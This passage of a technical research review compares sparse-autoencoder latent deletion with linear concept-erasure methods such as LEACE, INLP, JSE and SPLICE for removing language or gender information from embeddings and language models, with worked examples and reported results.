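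Their method, LangSAE, selects latents by how often they are active in each language. A latent counts as frequent in a language if it is active on at least 99.9% of that language's texts. To edit an embedding, they zero the latents that are frequent only in the embedding's language and any that are frequent in two or more languages. They then decode the remaining latents without adding back the reconstruction error, which is only 0.2% of the variance.

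The nDCG@20 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top. Deleting the chosen latents raised the average score from 0.536 to 0.653 on Belebele, a set of questions and passages with parallel translations, and from 0.714 to 0.861 on XQuAD, a similar dataset. Passing the embeddings through the SAE without deleting anything gave 0.541 and 0.720, so the deletions account for nearly all of the gain. For Chinese questions on Belebele, the average number of irrelevant Chinese passages in the top 20 fell from 17.0 to 5.3.

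These are the best results for plain zero ablation on document embeddings, but they depend heavily on the threshold:

| Share of texts on which a latent must be active | Belebele nDCG@20 | XQuAD nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.597 | 0.788 |
| 99.9% | 0.653 | 0.861 |
| 99.8% | 0.602 | 0.826 |
| 99.7% | 0.482 | 0.737 |
| 99.6% | 0.277 | 0.513 |
| 99.5% | 0.087 | 0.204 |

Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99.5% makes search almost useless, because many more latents pass it. This comparison uses the same benchmarks as the main results, so the best setting may look somewhat better here than it would on new data. The method barely helped a second embedding model, jina-embeddings-v3, whose Belebele score rose only from 0.540 to 0.543.

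It is also unclear whether the deleted latents represent language. When Kim and colleagues deleted only the latents frequent in a single language, the Belebele score fell to 0.518, below that of the unedited embeddings. The improvement came from also deleting latents frequent in several languages. A latent active on nearly every text in all ten languages would rank near the bottom by mutual information, although its average strength could still differ between languages.

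LangSAE needs far more labels than the methods discussed so far. Kim and colleagues computed the frequencies from 23.9 million segments labelled by language. The edit also requires the language of every query and document, because the latents to delete depend on it, whereas LEACE needs labels only for the fit. If the language is always known, an even simpler method is to subtract each language's average embedding and add the overall average, which makes the languages' averages exactly equal on the data used to compute them.

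Kim and colleagues tested neither this nor LEACE. Their only outside baseline, All-but-the-Top, removes the leading principal components without using labels, and it barely changed the scores. They also did not train classifiers to measure leakage. Huang and colleagues had mixed results with LEACE on short queries, so we can't assume it would match LangSAE here, but the comparison would take little compute.

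### No such test inside a language model

A search of preprints up to November 2026 found no experiment that gives SAE selection and LEACE the same small set of labels inside a language model. Several studies have part of it:

- *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the biographies and SAE latents from layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers pick out the gender latents by hand, set them to zero and pass the remaining latent values straight to an occupation classifier. LEACE is not among their baselines.
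- *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports that concept removal is more selective with SAE latents than with ordinary neurons, in both Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is with methods that edit neurons.
- *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares linear methods inside BERT. LEACE and Mean Projection removed grammatical information about as well as each other and changed the model much less than INLP, but the study has no SAE.
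- *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies LEACE and a sparse method, SPLiCE, to the same image embeddings. SPLiCE writes an embedding as a sparse sum of concept vectors, so it resembles an SAE but does not learn its own dictionary.

CLaS-Bench, a related test, measures how well methods steer a model towards a chosen output language. Methods that work directly on the activations beat directions taken from SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that the benchmark could use SAEs only at layers where trained ones were available, so the result may not reflect the quality of the SAEs' dictionaries. The test also differs from erasure because steering adds a language signal rather than removing one.

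Both methods have been tested on the biographies, but in separate studies. Karvonen and colleagues delete label-selected latents in SCR, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) applies LEACE to embeddings of the same dataset with all 28 professions. Without retraining the classifier, LEACE lowered accuracy on profession only from 81.3% to 81.1% and narrowed the gap between men and women in correctly identified professions from 14.2 to 12.1 points. The two studies use different professions and different measures, so their results don't show which method works better.

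## When the attribute is correlated with the task

Labels for an attribute also carry information about anything correlated with it. Suppose that 80% of the labelled men and 20% of the labelled women are professors, and that everyone else is a nurse. Let $g$ be the average difference between women's and men's activations within an occupation, and $o$ the average difference between nurses' and professors' activations within a gender. The share of nurses is 60 percentage points higher among women than among men. If the two differences simply add up, the gap between the class averages is

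$$\Delta = g + 0.6\,o.$$

More labels don't help with this problem. They only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

### What LEACE and a ranking do with the mixture

LEACE erases $\Delta$, so it removes some information about occupation along with gender. To see how much, suppose that $g$ and $o$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Each person then has a gender coordinate $x_g$ and an occupation coordinate $x_o$. After the edit, a linear classifier can use only scores whose weights are perpendicular to $\Delta$. In two dimensions, these are all multiples of

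$$s = x_o - 0.6\,x_g.$$

With equal numbers of women and men, the four groups have these average values:

| Group | Share of labelled people | Occupation coordinate | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Female professors | 10% | 0 | −0.6 |
| Male nurses | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Female nurses | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |

Women and men now have the same average score, 0.2. But male professors and female nurses, who make up 80% of the data, are 0.4 apart instead of 1. If each coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, a classifier that uses the occupation coordinate is right 95.2% of the time before LEACE. After LEACE, the best linear classifier is right for 71.6% of male professors and female nurses and for 98.9% of the other two groups. Its accuracy on a test set with equal groups is 85.3%.

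Gender also remains detectable within each occupation. Among nurses, women score 0.6 lower than men, because the edit compensates for the larger share of nurses among women by making each woman look less like a nurse. The two genders' averages match only while the mix of occupations stays the same. In a population where half of each gender are nurses, women average −0.1 and men 0.5, so a linear classifier can detect gender again.

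Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to hide gender in the labelled population has to remove the mixture, because occupation is evidence of gender. If an edit removed only $g$, an observer could still guess gender correctly 77% of the time from the occupation coordinate. But a fair occupation classifier requires removing $g$ and keeping $o$, so LEACE removes too much for that purpose.

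Ranking latents can do even more damage. Suppose a gender latent has activation 1 on women and 0 on men, while an occupation latent has activation 3 on nurses and 0 on professors. If the proportion of nurses is 0.6 higher among women than among men, the difference in mean activation between women and men is 1 for the gender latent and $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ for the occupation latent. The occupation latent therefore ranks first, and deleting it removes all the occupation information it carries.

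Mutual information does not depend on how strongly a latent activates, and it ranks these two latents correctly, with 1 bit for the gender latent and 0.28 bits for the occupation latent. But real gender latents predict gender less reliably. Latent B in the earlier example scores only 0.21 bits and would rank below the occupation latent.

If every labelled man is a professor and every labelled woman a nurse, the gap is $g + o$, where $g$ is the gender part and $o$ is the occupation part. We can't separate the two using these labels, because any split fits the data equally well.

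Correlations can also distort a ranking when part of the model lies between the SAE and the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores computed from activations and outputs on ordinary text generally don't determine what an intervention will do. A probe's weight on a latent reflects everything that varies with the latent, whereas ablation changes only the latent. They tested single-latent ablations in four model-SAE pairs. Among ablations that had some effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. This problem doesn't arise for a linear classifier on the SAE's layer.

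### Why probes pick up the target

One might hope that a probe would ignore occupation if gender alone were enough for perfect predictions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it often won't. Their lemma makes three assumptions:

- The activation has separate coordinates for the attribute and the target.
- The attribute coordinates alone can classify every training example correctly.
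- The target coordinates also predict the attribute for the examples closest to the boundary of the ideal probe, which uses only the attribute coordinates. They need not predict it for anyone else.

Under these conditions, a probe trained to maximise its margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example) gives the target coordinates some weight. Logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution if trained long enough.

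A small example shows why. Give each person a gender coordinate and an occupation coordinate:

| Person | Original point | After projecting off the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female professor | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the gender coordinate classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally is also always right, with a margin of about 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out its direction moves the female nurse and the male professor to the same point. An occupation classifier that uses only the second coordinate was perfectly fair before the edit, but afterward it gives these two people the same prediction.

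Kumar and colleagues apply the lemma to INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. They prove that the first projection either mixes the attribute and target coordinates or damages only the target, and that later projections can't undo this. With enough rounds, INLP can destroy all the information in the activation.

They tested these predictions on four datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Attribute |
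|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

For each dataset, they first trained a "clean" classifier on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so it had no reason to rely on the attribute. Removing the attribute should then leave the classifier's answers unchanged. They ran INLP on versions of the data in which the attribute and task labels agreed for between 50% of examples (no correlation) and nearly all of them.

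On the synthetic data, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation, and faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, it did the same at every level except zero correlation. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. When the task and attribute labels agreed for 80% of the synthetic examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, INLP had made a clean classifier depend on sentence length. Changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit.

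Adversarial training, which trains the model to predict the target while making the attribute harder for a probe to predict, also failed to remove the attribute fully. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy fell only to the rate at which the target and attribute labels agreed. Even perfect removal would leave it there, because the target predicts the attribute at that rate. A probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether any of the attribute's own features remain.

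Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on probes has similar problems. LEACE doesn't train a probe, so the lemma doesn't apply to it directly, but its class averages still contain the target, as the worked example shows. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* by repeating the clean-classifier test with LEACE included. They used a BERT model trained on MultiNLI, and the attribute was whether the second sentence ended with two exclamation marks. LEACE reduced accuracy on the target, and reduced it more when the correlation was stronger.

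### Balancing the labels

The simplest remedy is to weight the examples so that each combination of gender and occupation counts equally. The gap is then $g$, the average of the gaps among nurses and among professors. The same weights reduce the occupation latent's difference in mean activation to zero, so balancing helps both methods. Another option, which Kumar and colleagues use to train clean probes, is to keep only the examples with one value of the target, such as the nurses.

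Balancing requires occupation labels as well as gender labels, and it makes small samples noisier. With 20 women and 20 men in the 80/20 mix, there are only four female professors and four male nurses, and each of these groups determines half of its gender's average. If the noise is the same in every group, a weighted sample of $n$ people per gender is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = 4q(1-q)\,n$$

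people from a balanced sample, where $q$ is the share of one occupation within a gender. For $q = 0.8$ and $n = 20$, this gives 12.8. For $q = 0.95$ it gives 3.8, and for a perfect correlation it gives zero. Strong correlation therefore makes the problem of scarce labels worse.

The direct comparison on document embeddings largely avoids this difficulty. Every document in the Swiss corpora exists in all three languages, so language is not correlated with subject. Kiepura and colleagues also limited the number of policy documents per topic from each source. They state that they did not study the effect of correlations with the target. LEACE's better results in this comparison may not carry over to a collection where, for example, most of the tax cases are in German.

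### Linear methods that protect the target

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), the method that Holstege and colleagues propose, learns directions for the attribute and the target together. It fits a logistic regression for each and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It then projects out the target direction and repeats until little target information remains, at which point the attribute direction should be free of it. Next, it removes that attribute direction and looks for another. A direction counts as part of the attribute only if it predicts the attribute better than guessing the most common class would, and better than it predicts the target.

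JSE did better than INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and adversarial training on synthetic data and two image datasets when the methods were trained on correlated data and tested on uncorrelated data, especially when the correlation was strong. On MultiNLI, it did about as well as LEACE and R-LACE, possibly because the two concepts overlap in BERT's representation.

The true coordinates of the synthetic data are known, so what each method kept could be measured. LEACE removed part of the target coordinate and left information about the attribute coordinate, even though the attribute's label was no longer predictable. The score $s = x_o - 0.6\,x_g$ in the worked example behaves the same way, since it still contains gender but in a form that cancels out on average.

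JSE gives up LEACE's guarantee and assumes that the attribute and the target lie in perpendicular directions. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, a 2025 paper by two of the same researchers and Shauli Ravfogel, keeps the guarantee. Its method, SPLICE (unrelated to the similarly named SPLiCE), finds the smallest affine edit that satisfies two conditions:

$$M\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad M\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}.$$

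Here $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance of the activation with the attribute and $\Sigma_{xy}$ its covariance with the target. LEACE imposes only the first condition.

SPLICE can't recover information that LEACE destroys. Both remove the same direction, so retraining without regularization gives identical predictions after either edit, as in the earlier result. SPLICE helps when the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes it harder for the classifier to use a target signal that the edit has shrunk.

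The researchers tested the penalized case by removing gender from biographies while preserving whether the person was a professor. They varied the correlation between gender and profession in the training data and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. As the training correlation grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both average and worst-group accuracy.

They also edited the last layer of Llama language models and kept the later weights fixed. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes about professions, such as the association of plumbers with men, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no effect.

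| Model | Score | No edit | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE removed most of the stereotype but also weakened the effect of factual gender, most severely in Llama 3 8B. SPLICE kept more of that effect but strengthened it well beyond its original level in both Llama 2 models. The paper reports that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers and offers no theory of when it should beat LEACE.

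Neither method works when the correlation is perfect. SPLICE's two conditions then require the same direction to be both removed and left unchanged. JSE's two sets of labels are identical, so they don't identify which of its directions represents gender.

### Striking latents off the list

If the list of latents includes one for hospital wards and one for "she" and "her", a person can choose to delete only the pronoun latent, a choice that can't be made from the labels alone. LEACE produces a single direction, $g + 0.6\,o$, and there is no obvious way to drop the $0.6\,o$ term from it.

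Marks thinks most of the expected value of interpretability comes from correcting a known problem when no data separate the unwanted behavior from the wanted one, and only about 35% from finding unexpected problems. His example of such a correction is SHIFT, and the only other technique he knows of that can do this is the concept bottleneck.

One commenter doubted that such cases arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The doubt seems justified for gender and occupation, because female professors and male nurses are easy to find. It seems less justified for Marks's other example, in which a model might answer with what it believes or with what it expects the human to believe. People who don't know the right answers themselves may struggle to build a dataset that separates the two.

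A reader is also less necessary when target labels exist and the correlation is imperfect, because JSE's second test would work on latents too. In the worked example, the occupation latent predicts occupation perfectly but gender only 80% of the time, so a program could rule it out.

Reading the latents helps only if each one represents either the attribute or the task. If a latent mixes the two, like the earlier one for "actress", a reader can only keep or delete the whole latent. The reader also has to tell which of the two a latent represents. A latent for maternity wards might reflect a nurse's specialty, or it might be a cue that a biased classifier uses to detect women.

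One could also use the latents to edit LEACE's direction, though nobody appears to have tested this. One would remove the occupation latents' contributions from the gap $\Delta$ and have LEACE erase the rest of the vector. In the worked example, this would turn $g + 0.6\,o$ into $g$ if the occupation latent accounted for all of $o$. The edit would still be efficient, but LEACE's guarantee for the labelled data would no longer hold, which is unavoidable if occupation is to remain.

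### A language model as the reader

Inspecting latents by hand takes time, so Karvonen and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the 2024 paper that introduced SCR. For each latent, they gave Claude the five passages that activated it most, from a sample of 10,000 web texts, and the five tokens it promoted most. Claude rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. In the version modelled on SHIFT, they ranked latents by their effect on the biased classifier and deleted those that Claude judged unrelated to the target.

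The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the ratings differed. After the revisions, Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If both raters considered half the latents related to a concept, these values would mean they agreed on 72% and 79% of the latents. Agreement on new latents could be lower, because the researchers used these examples to revise the prompt.

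The language model often gave a score of 0 to latents that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. In the SHIFT version, wrongly giving a 0 to a latent related to profession would delete a latent that the classifier needs, which is the damage that reading should prevent.

They also report a correlation of 0.81 between SHIFT scores with and without the language model's filter. Each data point is one SAE, so an SAE that scores well without the filter usually scores well with it. This is useful for a benchmark, because leaving out the filter saves compute and gives a similar ranking of SAEs.

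The correlation between scores with and without the filter can't show whether reading improves the result. Suppose three SAEs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 without a filter. The correlation would be exactly 1 if reading raised these scores to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, or if it lowered them to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Measuring the benefit would require the change in each SAE's score, averaged across the SAEs.

A better test would use labels in which gender and occupation are strongly correlated to rank the latents, delete the top 20 with and without a reader's corrections, and compare accuracy on balanced data. SHIFT is still the best available evidence, although deleting gendered words worked about as well as SHIFT did.

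### Editing only some inputs

Another possible advantage of zeroing latents is that, unlike LEACE, it leaves some inputs exactly as they were.

This advantage shrinks as the list grows. If each of 20 latents is active on 10% of biographies, independently of the others, deleting all 20 changes 88% of biographies. If each is active on only 2%, deleting them still changes about a third. Averaging activations over tokens raises these percentages.

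An edit that changes fewer inputs can still make a larger change overall. Suppose half the people are women, one latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has activation 1 on every woman and 0 on every man, and a linear score separates women from men without error. Zeroing the latent moves each woman's representation by 1 and leaves the men's in place, for a mean squared displacement of 0.5. LEACE moves everyone's by 0.5, for a mean squared displacement of 0.25. Which edit is better depends on how the classifier responds to each.

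Linear methods can be selective too. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, argue that removing a direction from every input harms those that never had the attribute. In their example, an image classifier recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Suppressing the direction for hurdles may also suppress stripes, which the classifier needs to recognise zebras. They therefore apply the edit only when the classifier predicts a particular class or when a separate detector finds the unwanted feature. They demonstrate this with a projection that resets the unwanted component to its average on clean images:

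$$x' = x - v\,v^\top (x - \bar{x}_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $v$ has length 1. They state that the same approach works with LEACE and other linear methods. On synthetic bird images and photographs of skin lesions, the selective edit did less harm than editing everything, while the classifiers' reliance on the unwanted feature stayed low. Selectivity therefore doesn't require an SAE, although an SAE latent has a built-in detector and the linear version needs a separate one.

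They also measured how far ordinary labelled data can distort a direction. They added an artificial feature to images and compared the actual change in activations with two estimates of its direction. One used pairs of images that differed only in the added feature. The other used ordinary images with and without the feature, which can also differ in other ways.

| Images and added feature | Cosine with true change, matched pairs | Cosine with true change, ordinary data |
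|---|---|---|
| Birds, green box | 0.824 | 0.563 |
| Skin lesions, reflection | 0.617 | 0.469 |

These directions come from the feature's covariance with the activations, so for a two-valued feature they are parallel to the difference between class averages. In the worked example, the cosine between $g + 0.6\,o$ and $g$ is 0.86. The directions from ordinary data have lower cosines, although correlated features may not be the only reason. Directions from a classifier's weights had even lower cosines on both datasets, from 0.042 to 0.343.

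Selective editing suits a feature that an input either has or lacks, such as a band-aid in a photograph. It suits gender less well because there is no neutral group to leave alone. When the two groups are equally large, LEACE moves each one halfway toward the other, so applying the ordinary formula only to women would leave half of the original gap. Subtracting all of $\Delta$ from women's activations would close the gap without changing men's, but the user would have to know or predict each person's gender.

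There is little direct evidence about side effects on inputs without the attribute. Besides the small losses in legal search described earlier, Kiepura and colleagues found that their edits had little effect on judgements of sentence similarity. But their main SAE edit changes every document, so it can't test the advantage of a latent that is active on only some of them. A direct test would compare deleting selected latents with applying LEACE to the same activations, on inputs where those latents are inactive. If the SAE edit restores the reconstruction error, deleting the latents would cause exactly zero loss on those inputs, so the test would have to measure the damage from LEACE there and the damage from deleting latents on all other inputs.
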